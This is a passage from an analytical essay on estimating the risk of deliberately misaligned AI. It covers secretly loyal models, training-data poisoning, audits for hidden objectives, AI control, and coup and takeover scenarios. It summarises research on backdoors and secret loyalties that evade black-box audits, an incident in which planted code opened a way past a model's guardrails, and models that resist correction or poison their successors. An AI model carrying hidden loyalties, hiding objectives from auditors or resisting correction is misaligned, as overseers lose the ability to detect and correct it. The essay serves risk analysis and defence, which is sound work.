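| Developer wants AI to replace humanity | Excluded if the plan works, undecided if the AI has another goal | Outside the scenario | Excluded |
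| Model organism gets loose | Undecided: which intention counts? | Undecided | Undecided: nobody intended harm, but the reports focus on other models |
| Misaligned model corrupts its successor | Included if the first model's actions were unintended | Undecided | Included |

*AI Integrity* lists a misaligned AI as a possible attacker alongside states and terrorists, and assumes it has the same access to training systems as a human insider. If Opus 4.6 poisoned its successor's training data, it would be misaligning the successor deliberately, even though its own misalignment might have been an accident.

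The usual division into accidental and deliberate misalignment works well enough when a model faithfully serves a destructive designer, or when an employee or outsider corrupts a model. People may disagree about whether such a model is "aligned", but somebody plainly chose its objective in order to use it. The division works badly for a developer who knowingly gambles, an escaped model organism, an accidental loyalty that an executive decides to keep, a failed attempt to build humanity's successor, and a model corrupted by another model. In each case, someone or something made a deliberate choice, but that choice explains only part of the outcome.

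These cases are easy to miss when different people estimate different risks. Someone estimating accidents might leave out the developer who gambles, because that developer knew about the danger. Someone estimating deliberate harm might leave out the same developer, because the developer didn't want the harm. The sum of their estimates would then omit the gamble. If both included it, the sum would count it twice.

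## Tractability: whether deliberate misalignment can be estimated

The argument from well-meaning developers was that malice hardly changes the danger. Another possible argument for leaving out deliberate misalignment is that nobody can estimate the risk. Researchers can run experiments on how training goes wrong, but a forecast of deliberate misalignment depends on what a few unknown people will secretly decide to do. An analyst might therefore agree that a disloyal employee's model is a clear case of deliberate misalignment and still refuse to give a figure for the risk. Carlsmith, Cotra and Anthropic do not give this reason when they explain what their texts cover, so it is a reconstruction of a possible defence.

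### The case for leaving out the number

Researchers can train the same model many times, change one thing, and see whether the bad behaviour becomes more common. Other researchers can then check the result. But no experiment like this would show how often employees of AI companies tamper with models.

A record of past cases would help, but almost none exists, and any record would omit people who successfully hid a loyalty in an AI system. Ten years without a known case could mean that nobody had tried, or that somebody had tried and had not been caught.

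People also change their plans in response to defences. If a company starts checking its training data more closely, an attacker may wait, recruit someone with better access, or choose another company. Publishing an estimate could also change the risk, since a low one might lead companies to relax their checks.

Someone who accepts all this can still take the danger seriously by estimating the part of the risk that experiments can inform and saying that they have no estimate for the rest. That is more honest than inventing a figure, as long as readers don't take the missing estimate to mean zero risk.

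### Accident estimates also depend on human choices

Estimates of accidental catastrophe also contain many forecasts about people, so the contrast with deliberate misalignment is weaker than it looks. Premise 2 of Carlsmith's argument is about whether people will have strong incentives to build APS systems. Premise 4 depends partly on whether they will deploy systems that turn out to seek power, and premise 5 depends partly on whether they will bring the problem under control.

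Carlsmith gives these three premises probabilities of 80%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 21%. His probabilities for premises 1 and 3, which are mostly about technology, multiply to 26%. His judgements about human conduct therefore lower the final estimate at least as much as his judgements about technology. This split is rough because premises 4 and 5 also depend on how capable the systems are, but experiments on neural networks alone could not establish the probability of either premise.

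Carlsmith thinks we can do better than "brute agnosticism" about events decades away, though he concedes that thinking about them is hard and has some sympathy with people who distrust all such thinking. He points out that people who try to influence the future are often making bets about it, even if they never write down a forecast. A company deciding how much to spend on guarding its training data, for example, is making a bet about sabotage.

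Accidental takeover is also unprecedented, and an accidentally misaligned model, like the one in Cotra's scenario, could be as secretive as a human attacker.

Deliberate misalignment still differs from what Carlsmith forecasts, because it could depend on the character of one chief executive. Carlsmith forecasts the response of many companies and governments to profit and competition, which affect all of them and have parallels in older industries. It is easier to predict that some firms will cut corners to beat a rival than that a particular person will attempt a coup. But an estimate can give the probability that somebody who could do it will try without identifying who.

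### How security analysts approach the problem

Security analysts already have to judge the risk of espionage, sabotage and terrorism without knowing who will attempt them. They ask who would want to do it, who would be able to, and who would get the opportunity. *AI Integrity*, by Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne, applies this approach to tampering with AI systems:

| Attacker | Reasons to expect an attempt | What holds them back | Judgement |
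| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | Strategic gain, large budgets, a record of attacking nuclear programmes and industrial control systems | Diplomatic costs and retaliation | Most likely |
| Insiders | Legitimate access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring | Prosecution and civil liability | Moderately likely |
| Terrorists | Political influence, damage to US military systems | Little money or skill, retaliation or prosecution | Moderately likely to try, but less likely than states to succeed |
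| Misaligned AI systems | A chance to pass their goals to a successor | Too little ability when the paper appeared | Possible in the near future |

Banerjee and Aarne leave ordinary criminals off the list of main threats because ransomware and stolen data pay better for less effort. They did not need a record of past attacks on AI systems to reach this useful conclusion.

The method is better at ranking attackers than at measuring the risk. "Moderately likely" is as vague as Anthropic's "very low", and the judgements don't specify a time period. They also cover attacks far short of catastrophe, such as giving a model a political bias or making it less capable. A state that is very likely to attempt one of these could still be very unlikely to attempt anything worse.

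To estimate the risk of catastrophe from deliberate misalignment, an analyst would have to break it into steps: somebody tries to misalign a model, the training produces the model they want, the company misses the tampering, and the model is capable enough and well enough placed to do enormous harm. An estimate of accidental catastrophe doesn't need a separate probability for the first step, because companies are going to train models anyway. Experiments can't supply that probability, but they can help estimate the later ones.

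### Can someone train the model they want?

Deliberate misalignment is in one respect better suited to experiments than accidental misalignment, because a researcher can do much the same thing in a laboratory as an attacker would do. To study accidental misalignment, a researcher has to wait for it to happen or imitate it by training in the flaw on purpose.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a model with published weights, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each model to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances, by encouraging users towards extreme and harmful acts, and to act as an ordinary helpful assistant the rest of the time.

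They then tested each model on 200 conversations in which the loyalty was supposed to appear. It appeared in 70.0% of them for the smallest model, 69.5% for the middle one and 70.0% for the largest. When the conversation concerned a different politician, it appeared at most once in 100 conversations. When the tampered examples were a small part of the training data, the loyalty still appeared at rates between 55.5% and 64.5%.

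These results are good evidence that someone with full control of training can produce a narrow loyalty. They are weaker evidence that such a person could produce a model that makes its own long-term plans for its principal, which Lamerton and Roger did not try to build.

Outsiders have less control, but they may not need much data. *AI Integrity* cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a back door in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models learned from far more text. It also cites a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than the smaller ones did.

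Banerjee and Aarne take this to mean that the threat grows with model size. That is plausible, but the 250-document result covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters. A back door that responds to one cue is also much simpler than a loyalty, and they say it is unclear whether poisoning public data could produce a sophisticated loyalty. An outsider cannot control which documents survive the company's filters or what the model learns from them.

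Anthropic's attempts to create misaligned models, mostly with versions from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, suggest that it is hard to train a model to be coherently misaligned. One model from its research on reward hacking misbehaved in some settings but not in others, as if it had a general tendency to misbehave but no particular goal. Models that researchers had trained to lie about certain subjects readily admitted it when pressed. To give a model a coherent hidden objective, the researchers had to use what they call heavy-handed training.

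The two sets of results are compatible. Lamerton and Roger trained directly for one narrow behaviour, whereas Anthropic found only that small departures from its normal training do not readily produce a coherent or subtle bad objective. Accidents are likely to be small departures, but an attacker can make larger ones. The extra work would take time, however, and give colleagues more chances to notice.

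### Would the company notice?

Anthropic has also tested whether its audits would catch a bad model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which used three saboteurs and two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to read the results and say which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

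On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three. It had detected the other two in individual conversations, but overlooked them when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found the other two by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

Catching all three saboteurs is encouraging, but three cases are too few to give a reliable detection rate. An audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The exercise was also easier than a real case in one important way, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

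A company can also look for tampering in the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples of their data, and it found tampered examples even when they were rare, though it was less precise the rarer they were. Audits of the models' behaviour mostly missed the loyalty, a weakness that Kwon and colleagues also stress in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*.

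None of these experiments measured how often a company would catch a skilled attacker who knows its defences. A company could better estimate that rate by hiring people to attack its training and counting how many succeed. The estimate would be based on more than opinion, although the paid attackers might be less patient or less well funded than a foreign state.

### Banerjee's assessment

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (Banerjee, 2026) is the most direct attempt to judge the whole danger. Banerjee, who also worked on *AI Integrity*, argues that a secretly loyal model could cause a catastrophe only once three conditions hold at the same time.

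The attacker must be able to train in the loyalty he intends, and Banerjee thinks this condition is met or nearly met. The training could still spill over into other behavior. For example, someone might train Claude to nudge conversations about sanctions and nuclear policy towards North Korea's view, but Claude might learn to support authoritarian governments in general and so reveal the loyalty. Researchers produced a similar effect by accident when they trained models on examples of insecure computer code, and the models went on to endorse violence and say that AI should enslave humans. But recent experiments on secret loyalties, including Lamerton and Roger's, found little spillover, so Banerjee does not expect it to stop attackers.

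The model must also be able to conceal the loyalty, which Banerjee considers the least certain condition. A company can monitor a model's written reasoning and give it no private way to communicate, whereas a human spy can think in private and pass notes. Banerjee expects the company's advantage to shrink as models become more capable.

Finally, the model must be able to do enough harm. Banerjee thinks it would be enough for the model to automate AI research, persuade people at a superhuman level, or control robots and other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first, and it worries him most because a loyal model that trains its successors could pass its loyalty on to them.

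He concludes that secret loyalties will become a serious risk, probably within a few years, but he gives no overall probability. He also argues that they are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment, for five reasons:

- The attacker's method of inserting the loyalty might also give defenders a way to detect it, though Banerjee calls this a weak claim.
- The attacker will probably have to give instructions to an AI research system, so a company can watch what its staff ask for.
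- Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so one model can check another.
- Catching an attacker usually stops that person from trying again.
- The list of people whom a model might secretly serve is short enough to check.

Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority suspects, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies. Including every insider with access to training adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 more.

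Two of these reasons would also make the risk easier to estimate. First, an analyst can count the possible principals but cannot list every objective that a model might pick up by accident. Second, if loyalties at different companies are independent, one compromised model does not mean that the rest are compromised. A flaw in the usual training methods, by contrast, could affect every company at once. Independence helps less if one company pulls far ahead of the others, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

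He gives good reasons to expect that someone could do this, but says much less about how likely anyone is to decide to.

### Would anyone try?

The essay on secret loyalties and other schemer motivations argues that self-interested insiders far outnumber ideologues among the people able to tamper with training. *AI Integrity* does not list self-interest among insiders' motives, though it raises the concern that executives might use AI to advance their own interests.

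The argument from self-interest concerns what an insider would choose if he acted, and is little help in estimating how many will act. Nearly all bank employees are self-interested, for example, but very few rob the bank.

Fear of punishment probably deters some people, but it is hard to say how many. Banerjee and Aarne say that US espionage law clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under computer-fraud law, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access.

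The estimated risk depends heavily on the missing rate. Suppose there are 2,000 insiders, Banerjee's upper figure, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious attempt in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tries that year is then about 18%. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance, it is about 2%. The first risk is about nine times the second, but both individual rates are too small to measure by watching 2,000 people for a few years.

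Headcounts are even less useful for estimating the risk from chief executives, because there are so few of them. *AI Integrity* argues that chief executives face weaker checks than other staff, since they can often override security controls, justify unusual access and influence internal reviews. It cites Theranos, Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated without accountability.

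An analyst might derive a base rate from cases like these by counting how often the leaders of large companies commit and conceal serious crimes, then adjusting for how deliberate misalignment differs. The adjustment would be large, because corporate fraud usually serves to make money or hide losses, whereas inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system to seize control of a country is closer to treason. The count would also miss frauds that were never discovered.

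### Two incidents from 2025

Few actual incidents are on record, and neither of the two best known involved anyone seeking power through a hidden loyalty. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code that the developer of DeepSeek R1 used for training. According to *AI Integrity*, this gave users a way past the model's safety guardrails. The incident shows that one outsider can deliberately alter a leading model without breaking into the company, but the model did not pursue anything on Pliny's behalf.

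In July 2025, Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Kwon and colleagues mention the episode in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* as a case of a deployed model systematically consulting one person's views.

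If xAI's explanation is correct, the episode was an accident. It would then show that a widely used model can defer to one powerful person without anyone planning it, but it would not be evidence that company leaders try to bring about such deference. Because the cause can't be determined from the behaviour alone, anyone estimating the risk by counting incidents would need to know how each one came about, and often only the company could tell them.

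### What a number would rest on

At least one researcher has estimated a closely related risk. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and calls the figure "very made up".

He thinks it fairly likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that those executives will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that any of them would do something as egregious as ordering a secret loyalty, or that it would work. The loyalty would have to spread to military systems, and the plotters would have to be confident that the AI was not secretly misaligned with them too. He suggests two steps of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and treats the result as in the range of 10%. He also wonders whether the figure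 should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the head of government.

Davidson's 10% is not an estimate of deliberate misalignment, because it includes coups in which AI systems openly obey a head of government and covers only one country. But he gives roughly the same probability for an AI takeover, so he at least treats the human danger as something that can be estimated, like the technical one. AXRP's interview also shows that such an estimate is weakest in its inputs. Nobody has measured either 40%, and changing both to 20% would cut their product from 16% to 4%.

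Some steps in an estimate of deliberate misalignment would have better support than others. Lamerton and Roger measured the success rate of training a narrow loyalty into a model, but not of training a broad one into a leading model. Anthropic has tested whether its auditors catch saboteurs, but it used only a few, and none were trained to hide. The date when models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe is a forecast, and accident estimates need a similar one. The probability that somebody makes a serious attempt is a guess, informed by a list of motives and a rough count of people with access.

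An analyst unwilling to make that guess could still publish a conditional estimate of the probability of catastrophe if a capable insider or a state makes a serious attempt. This would not require forecasting anyone's secret intentions. It would also set an upper limit on the risk from such attackers, since the chance that one of them tries cannot exceed 100%.

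## Different remedies: stopping an attacker and fixing a training process

An analyst might also leave out deliberate misalignment because it needs different remedies. Stricter access rules will not fix a reward that teaches a model to deceive, and a better reward will not stop an employee from tampering with the data. The argument runs:

1. Deliberate and unintended misalignment call for different interventions.
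2. An analysis meant to guide one set of interventions does not need to estimate the risk that the other set addresses.
3. So an analysis of unintended misalignment does no harm by leaving deliberate misalignment out.

Several writers defend the claim that the two problems need different interventions. Google DeepMind's safety plan separates misuse from misalignment partly because hostile people and hostile AI systems call for different measures. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee describes defences against secret loyalties that would not work against accidental misalignment. Neither uses this difference to argue that a risk estimate can ignore one of the problems. Carlsmith's report doesn't make that argument either, since he sets aside the question of which interventions could lower the risk. The full argument is therefore another reconstruction, though a natural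 one for a field in which some people study training and others study security.

### What works only against a person

To make a model secretly loyal, somebody has to tamper with something such as the training data, the code or the finished weights, and a company can guard all of these. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought recommends dividing the work, so that the people who write the rules for a model's behaviour do not also produce the training data or run the training. Several people would review all the code. The company would also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and use it to check later that nobody had altered them. Two employees could still conspire, one writing the code and the other approving it, but each would have to trust the other to keep quiet.

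These precautions would not have helped with Karnofsky's evaluator, because nobody tampered with anything. He was doing his job and marked down a correct answer because he believed the opposite. A second reviewer might notice an obviously bad reward, but not if they share the evaluator's mistake.

Fear of getting caught can also deter an attacker. Banerjee thinks companies only have to make inserting secret loyalties hard enough, rather than impossible, and the consequences severe enough, that a rational person won't try. This requires a credible chance of detection and a credible response. If a company catches the employee responsible and locks him out, it can retrain the model with much more confidence, whereas an accidental flaw may come back in the next training run for the same reasons as before. Deterrence works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or remove completely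 from a network.

Some potential attackers may not have a plan. Forethought suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they had an easy opportunity. In that case, safeguards could prevent most attempts, even if a determined chief executive could remove them.

Defenders also know roughly whom an inserted loyalty might serve. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls this a foothold that defenders lack against accidental misalignment. Auditors can test whether the model treats any of the likely principals differently. They can also pose as the principal, because a model that takes instructions from one person needs some way to recognise that person. A model that picked up a strange objective by accident may have no principal to impersonate.

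Lamerton and Roger found that auditors detected more of the secret loyalties when they knew whom the models were loyal to, but still not many. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, questioning those models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general structure.

Unlike an ordinary training process, an attacker can study a company's defences and adapt to them. *AI Integrity* opens with an imaginary operation in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers study an AI company's data filters, work out what gets past them, and flood public code repositories with it. An attacker who knows how a company audits its models could likewise keep adjusting their methods until a model passes.

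This contrast is smaller than it looks, because a company that retrains a model until it passes its tests may select for problems that are harder to detect, as Magma does in Cotra's scenario. Nobody at Magma is trying to defeat the tests, but the result can be much the same as if someone were.

| Measure | Against deliberate misalignment | Against unintended misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict access to training | Keeps some attackers out | Does not correct a flawed reward |
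| Require several people to approve changes | Forces an attacker to deceive or recruit others | May catch obvious mistakes |
| Punish tampering | Deters people with something to lose | No effect |
| Test for loyalty to likely principals | Narrows the search | Finds only accidental loyalties |
| Improve rewards and training tasks | Little effect if an attacker adds his own examples | Addresses the cause |
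| Audit for hidden objectives | Useful | Useful |
| Monitor the model in use | Useful | Useful |

The claim that the remedies differ is therefore mostly right about prevention, but much less accurate about what a company should do once it has a model that might be misaligned.

### What works against both

Auditing a model for a hidden objective is a similar task whether somebody inserted the objective or it arose by accident. Forethought cites an exercise in which Marks and colleagues (2025) asked teams to find a model's hidden objective. The team that could only converse with the model failed, while every team with access to the training data succeeded. Marks and colleagues developed their method with accidental objectives in mind, but Forethought thinks it applies even more directly to secret loyalties.

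Tampering tends to leave evidence. Marks and colleagues trained an objective into their model on purpose, so the data contained evidence of it. An accidental objective might come from thousands of ordinary examples, none of which looks suspicious alone. Their auditing exercise is therefore better evidence that auditors can find inserted objectives than that they can find accidental ones.

Monitoring a model in use also helps against both attackers and faulty training, because it does not require anyone to know where a bad objective came from. *AI Integrity* recommends "AI control", which means watching for malicious behaviour and blocking it, on the assumption that a company may never be certain its model is sound.

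Even access restrictions protect against misaligned AI as well as people, because both could tamper with training. Requiring a person to approve every change to the training data makes it harder for an employee to insert a loyalty into the model, and harder for a misaligned model that helps to train its successor to pass on its objective.

Although the techniques overlap, the company may need different people to carry them out, since a chief executive who had ordered a secret loyalty could overrule the company's own auditors. To limit conflicts of interest, Forethought prefers outside auditors with access to the model's internal workings, the training data and, ideally, the code. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that an attacker with access to training could also corrupt the monitoring system, and recommends that governments get AI systems and the tools for evaluating them from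 different sources. A company that worried only about accidents would have little reason to pay for this independence.

### Why difficult alignment discourages attackers

The difficulty of alignment also connects the two problems. Society loses if a powerful model acquires any dangerous hidden objective, but an attacker succeeds only if the model acquires the one he chose. To achieve that, he has to solve a version of the alignment problem and be confident that he has solved it. If alignment is very hard, accidental misalignment becomes more likely, but some people who would otherwise insert a loyalty into a model will fail or not try.

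In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, the chief executive of an AI company takes over. The scenario assumes that people can align AI systems to goals of their choosing, which the AI Futures Project says "might very well be false".

The attacker's alignment problem can be harder than the company's. Banerjee imagines someone who inserts a loyalty nine months into a year-long training run. The company's remaining three months of training could erase the loyalty unless the attacker has also taught the model to resist changes to its values. He could avoid this by acting at the end of training, but companies keep updating their models after release, so training may have no clear end. And if he teaches the model to resist correction but gets the loyalty wrong, the model will pursue something neither he nor the company wanted, and will be hard to correct.

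There is little evidence so far that this difficulty stops people. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into small models without much trouble. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that he expects secret loyalties to become feasible before accidental scheming. A model that schemes by accident has to work out for itself how to pass every test and when to act. An attacker with many capable AI systems can have them do this research in advance and train the model on the results.

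The filter is probably stronger for the most ambitious attacks. An attacker who plans to give a model control of an army can tolerate fewer errors than one who wants it to slip a favourable phrase into a few conversations, because one serious error might mean that the army no longer obeys him.

Believing that alignment is hard discourages an attacker, whether or not the belief is true. Davidson describes a president who wants AI systems to run the military and obey only him. If the president knows that the systems are misaligned, he would be unwise to give them the weapons. If he wrongly thinks that they are aligned, he may stage a successful coup before the systems remove him. The difficulty of alignment would not have prevented the coup, and the public would have suffered both a coup and an AI takeover.

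Better alignment methods can help an attacker by making his AI systems more reliably loyal and giving him the confidence to use them. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, observes that alignment is the technology that makes the president's army loyal. Davidson accepts that solving alignment would raise the risk of a coup if everyone would otherwise have known it was unsolved. But he thinks people may well trust systems that only seem aligned. In that case the coup could happen anyway, and solving alignment would mainly determine whether the president or the AI ends up in charge.

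This applies more to some kinds of alignment research than to others. A method for giving a model precise objectives helps whoever controls the training, whereas a method for finding hidden objectives mostly helps auditors. An attacker could also use the second method to check his own work.

### Would attackers fear a double-cross?

Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, infers from the filter effect that measures against secret loyalties might also reduce the risk of an AI takeover, by making attackers less likely to hand power to an AI. An attacker who thinks his AI is loyal will want to give it a great deal of power, and he can't easily have people supervise it, because most people would oppose what he is doing. If the AI is secretly misaligned, he has given it an excellent opportunity to take over.

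If the corollary holds, even someone who cares only about AI takeover has a reason to work on preventing deliberate misalignment. That reason is weaker if fear of a double-cross already stops nearly all attackers, because there would be few handovers left to prevent.

Filan hopes this fear would be a strong deterrent. An executive who has trained an AI to hide its loyalty from everyone else should wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. Even if he is 95% sure it is loyal, there is a 5% chance that his coup will hasten an AI takeover. Filan thinks this is a bad bet for someone whose life is already comfortable.

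Davidson is not convinced, because the company may have sophisticated tests that nobody has taught the model to pass, and good results on those tests would be reassuring. He adds that companies might deploy a model despite a 5% chance of misalignment, and that training a loyalty into it need not raise that chance much. Filan replies that a coup would require the company to spread its AI further and faster than it otherwise would, including into the military. Davidson concedes that this would make a worried company hesitate, though he has generally assumed that companies won't be very worried.

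Many attackers might accept a 90% risk of AI takeover for a 10% chance of controlling a loyal superintelligence. Filan's executive hesitates at a 5% risk, but a simple model shows how both could be acting consistently.

Suppose a potential attacker gives ruling the world a value of 1, an AI takeover a value of 0, and his present life a value of *s* somewhere between them. If he attempts a coup, he ends up ruling with probability *p*, and otherwise the AI takes over. If he does nothing, he thinks there is a probability *q* that AI will take over anyway. Ignoring punishment and any concern for other people, he will attempt the coup when

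*p* > (1 − *q*) × *s*

An executive who values his present life at 0.96 and sees no other risk of takeover needs to be more than 96% sure of success. A dictator who expects his enemies to overthrow and kill him might value his prospects at only 0.05, and would accept a 10% chance of success. But the executive would accept it too if he thought AI was 90% likely to take over anyway, because his threshold would fall to 9.6%.

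Pessimism about alignment does not reliably deter attackers. It lowers an attacker's confidence that his AI will obey him, but it can also convince him that he has little to lose. Fear of punishment and ordinary decency would raise the threshold for attacking, but nobody has measured by how much. The filter effect is a reason to lower an estimate of deliberate misalignment, but not to treat the risk as negligible.

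### Dividing money and staff

An analysis of one risk does not always need an estimate of the other. A researcher choosing between two ways of rating a model's answers can ignore disloyal employees, but the researcher's employer has to consider them too when deciding whether to hire another researcher or another security engineer.

Suppose a company can hire either another researcher or another security engineer. The risk from unintended misalignment is 5%, and the researcher would remove one fiftieth of it, or 0.1 percentage points. The engineer would remove one twentieth of the risk from deliberate misalignment. If that risk is 1%, the engineer would remove 0.05 points, and the company should hire the researcher. If it is 4%, the engineer would remove 0.2 points and would be the better choice. The company therefore can't decide whom to hire from the estimate of unintended misalignment alone.

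Showing that unintended misalignment is the larger risk would not be enough either. In the example it is larger in both cases, yet the engineer is sometimes the better hire. If Banerjee is right that secret loyalties are easier to defend against, a given amount of money may remove a larger share of the risk from secret loyalties than of the risk from unintended misalignment.

People who count only unintended misalignment will also undervalue measures that reduce both risks. If the risk from unintended misalignment is 5% and the other risk is 4%, an audit that removes a tenth of each reduces them by a combined 0.9 percentage points. They will value it at 0.5 and may decide that it costs too much.

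Other measures reduce one risk while increasing the other. Forethought discusses proposals to merge leading AI projects into a single national one. A merger could ease the race between companies, allow more spending on safety and make the models harder to steal. But there might be nobody outside the project with the expertise to check its models for secret loyalties, and the military would depend on a single supplier. Forethought concludes that governments should avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and an analyst must assess both kinds of risk to apply that advice.

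The choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a policy lowers the chance that a person seizes power by five percentage points but raises the chance of an AI takeover by one. The policy is worthwhile if rule by that person would be half as bad as an AI takeover, but it does more harm than good if that rule would be only a tenth as bad.

The argument from different remedies therefore works for an analysis meant to help engineers choose between training methods, but works poorly for one meant to help a funder set priorities or a company decide whether to release a model. Carlsmith's estimate could help his colleagues at Open Philanthropy assess the case for work on unintended misalignment, but not decide how to divide a budget between that work and protecting training from tampering.

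Leaving deliberate misalignment to security specialists is also harmful if they don't take it on. *AI Integrity* finds that these specialists have begun to protect models against theft but have no comparable framework for tampering. According to the paper, market incentives alone probably won't pay for the necessary research and engineering. Banerjee is also not confident that the leading companies have put the relevant monitoring, logging and security in place.

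## What is left without a number, and how much it could matter

A company or funder needs to know both risks to divide a budget sensibly, but the best-known estimates mostly cover one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats misalignment and harmful human use as separate routes to catastrophe, and points out that an omitted route counts as zero only if the analyst explicitly assumes so. The paper gives no probabilities, so a reader who wants the total has to estimate the missing part. How to do that depends on whether the published figure is a joint or a conditional estimate.

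### Adding to a joint estimate

Let U be a catastrophe caused by unintended misalignment and D a catastrophe caused by deliberate misalignment. The probability of at least one of them is

P(U or D) = P(U) + P(D and not U)

Carlsmith's 5%, which he calls a lower bound, is roughly an estimate of P(U). The second term covers only futures in which D happens and U does not, so no future counts twice. If P(U) is 5%, P(D) is 4% and the two events are independent, the second term is 3.8% and the total is 8.8%.

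An existential catastrophe may leave nobody able to cause another, so an estimate of U should allow for the chance that D comes first. An author who never considered D has estimated the risk of U in a world without D. In that case, the 5% falls to 4.8%, because D comes first in 4% of futures, and adding the full 4% for D again gives a total of 8.8%.

The size of D matters much more than this correction. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody tries, a 50% chance that the training works, a 40% chance that the company misses the tampering and a 20% chance that the model can do enormous harm. D then has a probability of 2%, and the 5% estimate leaves out more than a quarter of the total. If those chances are instead 5%, 50%, 20% and 10%, D has a probability of 0.05% and hardly matters beside the 5% estimate. The evidence on motives and detection is too thin to rule out either set of numbers.

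### Weighting a conditional estimate

Now let C be a catastrophe from misaligned AI of either kind, and let T mean that developers try to align their systems. Then

P(C) = P(C|T) × P(T) + P(C|not T) × P(not T)

As an illustration, suppose there is a 95% chance that developers try, a 5% risk of catastrophe if they do, and a 30% risk if they do not. The total is 4.75% + 1.5%, or 6.25%. Other invented numbers can make the second part negligible or dominant:

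| Example | Chance that developers try | Risk if they try | Risk if they do not | Total risk | Share from not trying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 95% | 5% | 30% | 6.25% | 24% |
| Nearly everyone tries | 99% | 5% | 10% | 5.05% | 2% |
| Many do not try | 70% | 5% | 60% | 21.5% | 84% |
| Trying works very well | 95% | 0.5% | 30% | 2.0% | 76% |

In the last example, developers are as well-meaning as in the first, but their efforts succeed much more often. The total risk is lower, though the 0.5% leaves out three quarters of it.

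The formula is easy to apply, but T is hard to define when there are many developers. Suppose 20 developers can build dangerous systems, and each independently has a 99% chance of trying to align them. If T means that all 20 try, it has only about an 82% chance of being true. When it is false, usually only one developer isn't trying, which may be less dangerous than a whole industry that isn't trying. If T means only that the leading developer tries, it has a 99% chance of being true, but the estimate of P(C|T) then has to include the danger from the other 19.

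The part of the risk that comes from not trying includes both developers who want a dangerous system and developers who can't be bothered to make a safe one, so it isn't an estimate of deliberate misalignment. It also leaves out deliberate misalignment that happens when T is true, since an employee can corrupt the model of a company that is trying hard. If the 5% in the starting example covers only accidents, and tampering adds one percentage point to it, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 7.2%.

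### Why the two routes are not independent

The sums above treat each risk as a fixed number, but both depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. Difficulty makes accidents more likely but, through the filter effect, discourages or defeats some attackers. With invented numbers, and ignoring the small overlap between the two routes, the effect looks like this:

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
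| --- | --- | --- |
| Unintended misalignment | 10% | 1% |
| Deliberate misalignment | 0.5% | 3% |
| Total | 10.5% | 4% |
| Share left out of an estimate of unintended misalignment | About 5% | 75% |

Someone who thinks both cases equally likely would put the risk from unintended misalignment at 5.5% and the total at 7.25%. If they then learn that alignment is easy, their estimate of unintended misalignment falls by more than four fifths, to 1%, but the total falls by less than half, to 4%. An estimate restricted to accidents overstates how much the total risk has fallen, and a funder who relied on it might cut safety spending too far.

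Bates says in *Dissolving AI Risk* that the probability that alignment is easy is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. In this example, the easy world is still safer, but it would not be if deliberate misalignment had a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe there.

Other factors may raise or lower both risks together. Rapid progress gives companies less time to find accidental flaws and to secure their training against attackers. A race between companies could do the same.

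One catastrophe can also change the chance of the other. In an online discussion of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant agrees that a successful coup would greatly reduce the remaining risk of an AI takeover. The coup would end the race within that country, though perhaps not between countries. It would also be evidence that alignment works, since the AI systems would have taken over a country and handed power to the person who instructed them. That evidence would be misleading if the systems were using that person as a figurehead until they could rule alone.

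### What wider forecasts include

Some forecasts cover more than unintended misalignment, so comparing them with narrower ones might show how large the missing part is. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published both kinds. Eleven of its members put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe before the arrival of what Carlsmith calls APS systems. They also gave a 38% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe of any kind if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. They took AGI to mean AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human workers would.

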